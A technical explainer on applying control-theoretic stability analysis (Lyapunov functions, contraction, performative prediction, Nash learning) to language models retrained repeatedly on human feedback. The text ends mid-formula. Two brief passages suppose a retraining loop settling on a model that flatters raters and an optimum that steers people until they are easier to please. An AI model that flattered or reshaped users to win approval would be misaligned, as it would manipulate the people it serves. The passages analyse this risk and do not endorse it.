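# Can control-theoretic stability analysis apply to models continually retrained on human feedback?

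## What would it mean for a continually retrained model to be stable?

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with feedback systems, whose present behaviour changes the input they receive later. Thermostats and autopilots are common examples. Within control theory, stability analysis is used to determine whether such a system settles down after a disturbance or a bad start. Its best-known method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose 1892 thesis showed how to prove that a system settles without first solving its equations.

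Developers of large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt, train a model partly on people's judgements of its answers, release it, collect judgements of the new version's answers and train again. Some consumer products repeat this cycle several times a day. The process is a feedback system because each version helps produce the training data for the next, and may also change the people who do the judging. Whether stability analysis can give guarantees here depends on what we count as the system and which of several meanings of "stable" we use.

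### One retraining round

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides each round into collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the model that produces the answers, written as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to each prompt x.

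*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, ratings, critiques and comparisons among the forms of feedback people can give. The usual choice is comparisons, in which the policy answers the same prompt twice and a person picks the better answer.

The reward model is a second model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects scores to choices:

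P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the data can fix rewards only relative to one another, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A stability check should therefore ignore the raw scores, because they can change from round to round while the model's behaviour stays the same.

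In the last step, an optimiser trains the policy to raise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. It is zero when the two policies agree, and the weight β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained only on answers like those of the reference policy, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

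*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact form of the best policy for a given reward model, which is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and one scores 1 higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the better-scored answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that optimisation can magnify scoring errors in this way. Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the same scoring error moves the policy further.

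The developer then deploys the new policy and the next round begins. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic described how to mix the new comparisons with the old, train new reward models and policies, and "reiterate this process indefinitely". The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version in which the current policy writes both answers and every choice is added to a growing dataset. Wolf and colleagues list the decisions that such a description leaves open. A developer can train the reward model on all past comparisons or only the latest, use one reward model or an average of several, and start the policy from its last version or from the original. These decisions are part of the system, so the same base model and raters could well form a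 stable loop under one set of decisions and an unstable loop under another.

### The state, and what can happen to it

Engineers describe a feedback system by its state, meaning everything one must know now to work out what comes next. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) puts AI systems in this form, with one operator that produces an output, another that returns feedback and another that makes the update. In RLHF three things can change between rounds: the policy, the reward model (together with the stored comparisons behind it) and the people, whose wants and standards may shift as they use the product. Call all of this together the state x. One retraining round is then a function F, and with t counting rounds,

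xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

Experiments often hold part of the state fixed. Wolf and colleagues replace human raters with a larger reward model that never changes. This makes the experiment repeatable, but it also removes one way a real loop might go wrong.

An equilibrium is a state x⋆ with F(x⋆) = x⋆. Another round of retraining leaves it as it was. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collect the definitions for systems that move in steps. An equilibrium is stable (often "Lyapunov stable") if for every tolerance R > 0 there is a starting distance r > 0 such that

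‖x₀ − x⋆‖ < r implies ‖xₜ − x⋆‖ < R for every round t

where ‖·‖ measures distance. Start close enough, and the system stays close for ever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, xₜ tends to x⋆ from every start within some such distance, so that small deviations die out. A loop in which retraining never changed anything would be stable without being asymptotically stable, since errors would neither grow nor shrink.

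The region of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system does reach the equilibrium:

{x₀ : xₜ → x⋆ as t → ∞}

The range of starting errors from which retraining converges can have a sharp boundary. Suppose each round of retraining cubes the model's error. An error of 0.9 shrinks to 0.73, 0.39 and then 0.06, while an error of 1.1 grows to 1.33, 2.36 and then 13.1. The equilibrium at zero is asymptotically stable, but the error converges to it only from starting values between −1 and 1. A stability guarantee for this loop is therefore little use to a developer who can't tell whether the first deployed model's error is in that range.

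Lyapunov's method avoids following every path. One looks for a function V of the state with

V(x⋆) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(F(x)) ≤ V(x)

This is a Lyapunov function, and it behaves like the height of a marble in a bowl. If one exists, the equilibrium is stable, and if V also falls strictly at every state other than x⋆, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Since V cannot rise, a system that starts in the set of states where V(x) ≤ k stays in that set in every later round. When V falls strictly, it follows from Bof and colleagues' results that such a set lies inside the region of attraction and so gives an estimate of it, provided the set is closed and bounded and lies where the conditions hold. For the cubing example, V = e² works between −1 and 1 but not beyond.

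The hard part is finding V. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) call the construction "hard work, demanding skill and experience" in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), who study robots, note in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* that there is no systematic way to do this for nonlinear systems. Any realistic model of RLHF is nonlinear.

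Contraction offers another way in. An update is a contraction if, for some c below 1 and every pair of states x and y,

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖

In a contraction, any two starting states get closer by at least the same factor each round. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, trace the idea to Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem that such a system has exactly one equilibrium and approaches it exponentially fast from any starting state. The theorem applies even when the equilibrium is not known beforehand, which is an advantage for RLHF, where nobody knows it. For deployed models, the loop gain is the factor by which one round multiplies the difference between two versions, and a contraction keeps it below 1. This condition is demanding, and the cubing loop fails it because it has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, while a contraction can have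 only one.

### A loop that halves its error

Let the state be a single number and let e be its distance from equilibrium, with a sign. If each round halves the error, then

eₜ₊₁ = 0.5 eₜ

and an error of 0.8 becomes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Take V = e². After one round V is a quarter of what it was, so V is a Lyapunov function and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable from any start. The update is also a contraction, with c = 0.5.

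No real round is this clean. The prompts differ, raters disagree or get tired, and training itself involves chance. The usual remedy in control theory is to add a disturbance dₜ to each step. If it never exceeds 0.1 in size, then

|eₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.5 |eₜ| + 0.1

If the error starts at 1, its worst-case values over the next five rounds are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and they keep falling towards 0.2. The error may never reach zero, but its long-run bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. V must still fall whenever the error is above 0.2, but it can rise when the error is smaller. For example, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.15 in one round.

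Input-to-state stability is the general form of this guarantee. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced it, and Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, gives the version for systems that move in steps. With D as the size of the largest disturbance, it requires

‖xₜ − x⋆‖ ≤ a(‖x₀ − x⋆‖, t) + b(D)

The term a depends on the starting point and fades to zero over the rounds. The term b grows with D and is zero when D is zero. In the halving loop, a is 0.5ᵗ|e₀| and b is 2D. Sontag also shows that a modified Lyapunov function V is enough to prove the property. V has to fall only when the state is large compared with the disturbance, just as e² falls outside the band. The property also implies that the error fades away if the disturbances do, as *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026)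 explains.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) treats contracting nonlinear systems under a disturbance of known maximum size, D. For the simple contraction defined above, the same sum as before limits the long-run error to D/(1 − c), which grows quickly as c nears 1. At c = 0.9, a disturbance of 0.1 leaves an error of up to 1, and at c = 1 the bound grows by 0.1 every round without limit. A loop can therefore meet the condition for convergence and still be too noisy to use.

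For RLHF, the disturbance must have a maximum size and come from outside the loop. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) applies the ordinary definition only where the disturbance distribution is bounded. If people's tastes drift for reasons unrelated to the model, and the equilibrium moves by at most 0.1 a round, the halving loop stays within 0.2 of it in the long run. Drift that the model causes belongs inside F, where it may raise the loop gain, and treating it as an outside disturbance could hide an instability.

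### Four claims that are easily confused

Calling a retrained model stable may mean that one training run converges, that successive rounds converge, that behaviour stays within a safe set, or that the end point is what people want. Proving any one of these does not prove the others.

Convergence of a single run describes what happens within one round, while the data and the reward model stay fixed and an optimiser improves the policy. Li and colleagues, for example, prove that gradient ascent comes close to the best policy as the numbers of steps and prompts grow, provided that the reward is linear in fixed features and known on the training prompts, and that the prompts cover those features well enough. But the sequence of deployed models can diverge even if every run converges perfectly. Suppose each round overshoots the equilibrium and lands on the other side, a fifth further away than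 before. The error would go 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, even though every training curve would show convergence.

Li and colleagues' proof relies on "algorithmic stability", which is a different notion again. A training procedure is stable in this sense if replacing one training example barely changes the result on any prompt. Learning theorists use this property to show that performance on the training data carries over to new data. It puts no useful limit on how far the result can move in the retraining loop, because deploying a new model can change all the examples at once. If replacing one of n examples can move the result by up to 1/n, replacing all n can move it by up to 1.

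Successive rounds can converge and still pass through states that nobody would accept. Let p be the error in the policy and m the error in the reward model, and suppose a round works like this:

pₜ₊₁ = 0.5 pₜ + 10 mₜ and mₜ₊₁ = 0.5 mₜ

The policy error p and the reward model error m both eventually shrink to zero. But if the policy starts out perfect and m = 1, p takes the values 10, 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.1 over the first five rounds. If values of p above 5 are harmful, the loop does harm in the first round. Serry and Liu (2024), in *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, study the stricter requirement that a system reach its equilibrium without ever leaving a specified safe set. A well-chosen Lyapunov function can certify this too. The sum of squares p² + m² fails because it rises from 1 to about 100 in the first round. The function V = |p| + 40|m| falls by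 at least a quarter every round, so p never exceeds 5 if the loop starts with V ≤ 5. With a perfect initial policy, that certifies reward model errors up to 0.125, though direct calculation shows that errors up to 0.5 are safe. Serry and Liu describe such caution as typical of estimates that rely on a Lyapunov function of preset form. A loop can also be safe without converging, for example if it alternates forever between two acceptable models.

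The end point need not be good, because the equation F(x⋆) = x⋆ contains no term for quality. Suppose raters mildly favour answers that agree with them. The loop might settle where the policy flatters raters, the reward model scores flattery highly, and new comparisons match those scores. Researchers who study such loops in prediction call a model performatively stable when it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, and a flattering model could meet that definition. In the halving loop, e measures distance from the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is 3 units from the answers people would want on reflection, e still shrinks quickly and provably towards zero, but the model settles 3 units from those answers.

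## When does repeated retraining converge?

The halving loop converges because we defined it that way. In an actual retraining loop, the error after one round depends on how much a newly deployed model changes the data and how much a change in the data alters the next model. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies such loops, in which predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default and the bank therefore charges more interest, default becomes more likely.

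Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, start from this example and prove a condition under which retraining converges.

### The retraining theorem

Let x stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for one piece of data. The distribution map D takes x to D(x), the distribution of z that results from deploying the model with parameters x. In the basic theory, D(x) depends only on x, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

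The theorem needs a measure of how strongly the data respond. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, or earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. If every data point shifts by 0.3 in the same direction, the distance is 0.3. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models x and y,

W₁(D(x), D(y)) ≤ ε‖x − y‖

Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who can alter some of the features they report to a bank, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. If the bank's model gives a feature the weight x, an applicant does best by lowering that feature by εx, where a larger ε means a smaller penalty. Changing the weight by 0.1 then shifts the feature by 0.1ε for every applicant, so this ε is exactly the sensitivity.

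In each retraining round the developer collects data from D(xₜ) and deploys the model that fits them best:

xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ) = the x that minimises the average of ℓ(z; x) over z drawn from D(xₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that is low when the model does well on z. Researchers call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. The theorem assumes the loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that as a function of x it curves upwards at least as sharply as γx²/2. It also assumes the loss is L-smooth in the data, which means that its slope in x changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit.

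Under these assumptions, if ρ = εL/γ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model x⋆, and retraining approaches it from any start:

‖xₜ − x⋆‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖x₀ − x⋆‖

The proof compares what retraining does to two deployed models, x and y, whose retrained versions are x′ = G(x) and y′ = G(y). The steps below follow the version in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

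1. On the data that y produces, y′ has the lowest average loss. The average slope there is zero.
2. Now swap in the data that x produces. The data move by at most ε‖x − y‖, and the slope changes by at most L per unit of movement, so the slope at y′ is now at most εL‖x − y‖.
3. On these data the lowest point is x′, not y′. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the slope at y′ must be at least γ‖x′ − y′‖.
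4. Steps 2 and 3 together give γ‖x′ − y′‖ ≤ εL‖x − y‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖.

(If the lowest point lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but the argument still holds with an inequality in place of the zero-slope condition.) G is therefore a contraction when ρ is below 1, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a unique fixed point from any starting point.

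The proof also gives us a Lyapunov function, V(x) = ‖x − x⋆‖², which shrinks to at most ρ² times its value in each round. We can't compute V in advance because we don't know x⋆, but we can instead use W(x) = ‖G(x) − x‖, the size of the change that the next round will make. W is zero only at the stable model and shrinks to at most ρ times its value in each round. The distance from x to x⋆ is at most W(x)/(1 − ρ).

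The speed of convergence depends heavily on how close ρ is to 1. The error is guaranteed to fall to a hundredth of its initial value within 4 rounds at ρ = 0.25, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is dropped. For example, the loss xz is linear in the model x, so it has no curvature. Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1 and the data z equal εx. If the deployed model is slightly positive, so are the data, and the best response is −1. The data then become negative, and the best response is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF.

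Some convergence guarantees hold even though a developer has a finite sample and rarely trains to the exact minimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there if ρ is below 1/2, though the sample they require grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each data point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that needs less computation per update, in which the developer takes one data point, makes one small gradient step and redeploys. If ρ is below 1, the step sizes are suitable and noise is limited, the expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

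### A loop with one parameter

Suppose that the loss is x²/2 − xz and that deploying x produces data with mean 1 + εx. The slope of the loss is x − z, so L and γ are both 1 and ρ is simply ε. The best fit to any dataset is its mean, and one round of retraining is

xₜ₊₁ = 1 + εxₜ

With ε = 0.25, the successive models are 0, 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, converging to 4/3. With ε = 1.5, they are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on, growing without bound.

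An equilibrium exists in the second case too. The model −2 produces data with mean 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, so retraining returns it unchanged, which makes it performatively stable by definition. But a developer who starts at −1.9 moves further away with each retraining, to −1.85, −1.775 and −1.66. The term "performatively stable" is unfortunate because it only means that the model is an equilibrium, and this one is unstable in Lyapunov's sense. When ρ < 1, retraining also converges to the equilibrium.

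A prediction can also push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when drivers crowd a road because it was forecast to be empty. If the data have mean 1 − 1.5x, the successive models are 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, overshooting the equilibrium at 0.4 by more each time. The sensitivity ε is again 1.5 because it measures the strength of the response, not its direction.

The two failures have different remedies. In the overshooting loop, training on all the data so far instead of just the latest batch makes the models run 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 and settle at 0.4. In the runaway loop, the same change only slows the divergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) likewise identifies settings where using data from earlier deployments improves convergence. Anthropic's practice of mixing new comparisons with old ones is a step in this direction, although,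 judging by its description, it was not designed with this theory in mind.

### Stable is not the same as best

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. With ε = 0.25, the loss of model x on its own data, which the field calls its performative risk, is

x²/2 − x(1 + 0.25x) = 0.25x² − x

This is lowest at x = 2, where it equals −1. At the stable model, 4/3, it is about −0.89. Retraining can't stay at 2 even if it starts there, because the model at 2 produces data with mean 1.5, so the next model would be 1.5.

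A model that misses the mean of its own data can have lower error than one that matches it, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Each coin carries a visible mark, +1 or −1, and its chance of landing heads depends on both the mark and the forecast. With illustrative numbers, let the forecast be 1/2 + x · mark and the true chance 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.25x) · mark, and score forecasts by squared error. The stable model has x ≈ 0.27. It forecasts 77% heads for a coin marked +1, and 77% of such coins do land heads. The optimal model has x = 0.4. It forecasts 90%, and only 80% land heads, but its average error is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because its overconfident forecasts make the coins more predictable.

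Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of getting a low loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the data as they are, while steering changes the data so that a low loss is easier to get. Performative optimality therefore isn't automatically the better goal. For a model trained on people's approval, the optimum might involve changing people until they are easier to please.

Optimal models are also harder to recognise than stable ones. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, checking whether a deployed model is stable requires only collecting its data, refitting, and seeing whether the fit improves. Checking whether it is optimal requires comparing its performance with that of every other model on the data that model would have produced.

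Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two. If the loss changes by at most K when a data point moves by one unit, then every stable model x⋆ and every optimal model x° satisfy

‖x° − x⋆‖ ≤ 2Kε/γ

In the one-parameter loop, with models restricted to the range from 0 to 2, K is 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.25/1 = 1. The actual gap is 2/3. The bound is useful when influence is weak, but ρ < 1 does not guarantee that it is small. If the data instead have mean 0.75x and the loss stays the same, each round multiplies the model by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0 from any start. The performative risk is x²/2 − 0.75x² = −0.25x², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst available model.

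### Strong influence

Some loops have no equilibrium. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, with squared error as its loss. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A school might produce a similar pattern by giving effective extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating is low. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, so no stable model exists. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which is off by 1/2, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are each off by 1.

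The jump at 1/2 causes the problem, because a tiny change in the model there produces a large change in the data and no finite ε is large enough. Such jumps appear wherever people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the threshold for intervention. Doctors who treat everyone above a given risk score create the same pattern.

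An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when the data doesn't jump as the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of allowed models is closed and bounded. Retraining may not reach that model when ρ is 1 or more, but a better procedure might.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. For example, imagine an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, where you are given the start of one path and must find an end. The path must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that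 always works. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone, is also PPAD-complete. Computer scientists generally expect that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems, so there is probably no efficient general method for finding an approximately stable model in this case.

The proof idea is short. Take a function T for which it is hard to find a point with T(x) = x, and suppose that deploying x produces data with mean

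(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

for some small λ. With the loss of the one-parameter loop, retraining returns this mean, so a model is stable only if T(x) = x. Anyone who could find stable models could therefore solve the hard problem. Yet when λ is small the data nearly copy the model, and the sensitivity is close to 1. The price is that models also look nearly stable when they aren't, so the hardness applies only to fine enough approximations. For quadratic loss and a linear response, Anagnostides and colleagues put the threshold at about ρ = 1 + δ/0.0147, where δ is the permitted error. At δ = 0.001 that is a ρ of about 1.07.

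They also show that the boundary is sharp, since efficient algorithms exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough margin relative to δ. Without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, they show that a developer who learns about the loop only by submitting models and observing what retraining returns may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every loop with ρ above 1, but they don't show how hard the problem is for a typical loop. In the linear case, the difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters. Without those limits, finding the stable model only requires solving a set of linear equations.

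Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a kind of loop where strong influence is manageable. He assumes that the outcome has a component that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, alongside the model's own effect, such as the extra views that a high ranking brings. If s is the stable signal and b the strength of the feedback, the average outcome after deploying predictions f is s + bf. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty λ on the size of the predictions gives

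fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ)/(1 + λ)

which converges whenever |b| is below 1 + λ. The runaway loop above has s = 1 and b = 1.5. With λ = 1 its models run 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and settle at 2. For feedback that reinforces predictions, Hardt shows that rescaling them to a fixed size after each round also works, however strong the feedback, from any start except one pointing exactly opposite to the signal.

Anagnostides and colleagues object that regularisation, the general name for such penalties, can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In this example it does replace the original equilibrium at −2 with one at 2. I don't think the developer loses much here, because retraining would never have settled at −2 and the signal points the other way.

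The objection is stronger when feedback differs from item to item. Suppose one video has quality 1 and no feedback, while another has quality 0.8 and feedback of strength 1. With λ = 1, Hardt's formula gives them limits of 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.8/1 = 0.8, so the worse video ranks first.

### Stability for a mixture of models

The hardness results concern single models. Farina and Perdomo avoid them by letting the developer use a mixture, which picks a model at random from a list each time the system needs one. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a developer can always use a no-regret learner to obtain an approximately stable mixture, even if the distribution map has jumps.

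A no-regret learner picks a model in each round, then sees that round's loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and this regret grows more slowly than T. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret learner when the loss is convex. The guarantee is useful for studying repeated retraining because it holds even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the model.

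A regret bound that holds when an opponent chooses the data also holds when the data respond to the model. So after T rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds that of any fixed model on the same data by at most the regret divided by T. Each round's data point is drawn from the distribution that the round's model produces, so chance errors average out to zero in expectation. An equally weighted mixture of the T models is therefore stable up to an error of regret/T. The argument does not depend on the sensitivity ε.

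After T rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and (log T)/T for strongly convex losses. If the slopes, the range of models and γ all equal 1, the error after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.015 for convex losses and at most about 0.0005 for strongly convex losses.

In the school example, retraining on only the latest outcome gave forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1. Retraining on all outcomes so far, which is a no-regret method for this loss, gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and the forecasts approach 1/2. The mixture becomes stable, and here it is also close to optimal. But the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1 because every other forecast falls just below the cut-off, so pupils get help in one round and lose it in the next. In other loops the models themselves may keep changing, since the theorem constrains only their average performance.

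A stable mixture can also have a high loss. One example is the runaway loop with data equal to 1 + 1.5x, with models restricted to the range from −10 to 10 and the loss (x − z)²/2, which leads to the same retraining rule. Retraining on all past data brings the model to 10 within about 30 rounds, and it stays there. The data are then at 16, and 10 is the closest permitted model, so the mixture approaches stability. Its loss approaches 18, while the model −2 would have had a loss of zero. The guarantee holds even though the loop ran away until it hit the limit.

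The number of deployments matters too, since a company may collect plenty of data but release only a few dozen models a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo find a stable mixture with error δ in roughly d · log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is below 1/d. Their method greatly reduces the number of deployments when a model has ten parameters and δ is very small, but it would need billions of deployments for a language model with billions of parameters.

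The same paper connects mixtures to the retraining theorem by showing that, when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. It also shows that with a nonconvex loss, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. Its counterexample uses the loss 1 − (z − x)² for models between 0 and 1, which falls as the model moves away from the data. If the data equal the deployed model, one of the two end points always has a loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's.

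### Data that depend on past models

So far the data have depended only on the current model, but people who use a product also remember earlier versions. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore replaces the distribution map with a transition map. This map takes the current data distribution and the new model and returns the next distribution. An equilibrium is now a pair consisting of a distribution that the model leaves unchanged and a model that fits this distribution best.

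Convergence can be harder when the data has memory, meaning that each dataset depends on the previous one as well as on the model. In one of their examples, each dataset is a single number, equal to 1 plus ε times the previous number plus ε times the model. Retraining sets the model equal to the latest number, so each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the last. This loop converges only if ε is below 1/2, while the same loop without memory converges if ε is below 1. At ε = 0.6, the loop without memory settles at 2.5, while the one with memory runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and diverges. Memory lowers the threshold because a lasting change in the model eventually moves the data more than it does in the first round. If the developer kept one model in place, the data would eventually move by ε/(1 − ε) per unit of change in the model, and this long-run sensitivity reaches 1 at ε = 1/2.

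Other kinds of memory only slow convergence or divergence. Suppose that a fifth of the population responds to the new model in each round and the rest of the data stay the same. In the one-parameter loop with ε = 0.25, the error then shrinks by 15% a round instead of 75%. With ε = 1.5, it grows by 10% a round instead of 50%. A developer watching only a few rounds could easily mistake this growth for noise.

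Brown and colleagues prove that ordinary retraining still converges at a linear rate when the transition map is insensitive enough. They also study waiting, in which the developer retrains only after the population has adjusted to the current model. When some groups learn about new models later than others, waiting takes about as many deployment rounds as ordinary retraining but fewer retraining runs.

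Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each round's data as partly a response to the model and partly drawn from an outside distribution that may drift. If half the data in the runaway loop came from outside, its gain would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the loop would contract, but the target it contracts towards would move with the outside data.

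Farina and Perdomo's argument also holds when the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. A no-regret learner still does about as well, on average, as the best fixed model on the data that actually arose. If early versions of a chatbot led its users to expect flattery, the learner is compared with the model that best fits those users, not the one that would have done best had they never changed.

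## Can a Lyapunov function be written down for RLHF?

Large neural networks don't satisfy the retraining theorem's convexity condition. Part of this problem disappears if we describe a policy by the probabilities it gives to answers instead of by its parameters. A Lyapunov function is then easy to write down as long as the reward model stays fixed. Finding one is harder when people's preferences form a cycle, and harder still when we refit the reward model every round.

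### A frozen reward model

Take a single prompt and a reward r(y) that never changes. Training moves the policy π in steps of size η, and a standard step (mirror ascent) picks the new policy that maximises

average of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] − (1/η) · KL(π_new ‖ π)

where the average is over answers from π_new. The bracket is the reward minus the current KL charge on that answer, and the last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The solution is

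π_new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η r(y))

The best policy for this reward is π⋆ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Raising π⋆ to the power ηβ gives π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(ηr), which is the same as the last two factors above. So

π_new ∝ π^(1−ηβ) · (π⋆)^(ηβ)

and each step replaces the policy by a weighted geometric average of itself and the optimum. Now take logarithms and compare two answers. The normalising constant cancels, and the error in their log-odds (the log of the ratio of their probabilities) is multiplied by exactly 1 − ηβ.

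This gives a Lyapunov function:

V(π) = the largest error in the log-odds of any two answers

It is zero only at π⋆, and each step multiplies it by |1 − ηβ|, so it falls whenever ηβ is between 0 and 2. It is also unaffected by adding a constant to all the scores, as a stability check for RLHF should be. In the earlier example of two answers whose scores differ by 1, the optimal log-odds at β = 0.1 are 10. With η = 1, the log-odds go from 0 to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and come within 1% of the optimum after 44 steps.

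V depends on the worst pair of answers, which the policy may almost never produce. KL(π⋆ ‖ π) is less strict because it averages over the optimal policy's answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) includes a lemma implying that each step multiplies this KL divergence by at most 1 − ηβ, if ηβ is no more than 1.

The proof assumes a fixed reference policy. If a developer makes each round's starting policy the new reference, a fully optimised round gives π_new ∝ π · exp(r/β). In the example, the log-odds then grow by 10 every round, without limit. Differences between two starting policies never shrink, so the loop gain is 1. Wolf and colleagues test a variant of this setup that measures the KL penalty from each round's starting policy, which is a blend of earlier policies.

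### Circular preferences

Using a fixed reward assumes that people's choices fit a single ranking, but they may not, even if each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters who rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so no set of scores can reproduce these majorities.

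Their alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium when both players have a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives each player's objective strict curvature, and identifies the solution as a "quantal response equilibrium", a concept economists use for players who make errors.

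The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, where the policy trains against its own current answers. The update is the same as before, except that the reward of y is now the chance that y beats an answer from the current policy. The target therefore moves whenever the policy does. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock slightly too often will shift towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. If the reference policy plays all three equally, each step multiplies a small error near the equilibrium by

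√((1 − ηβ)² + η²/12)

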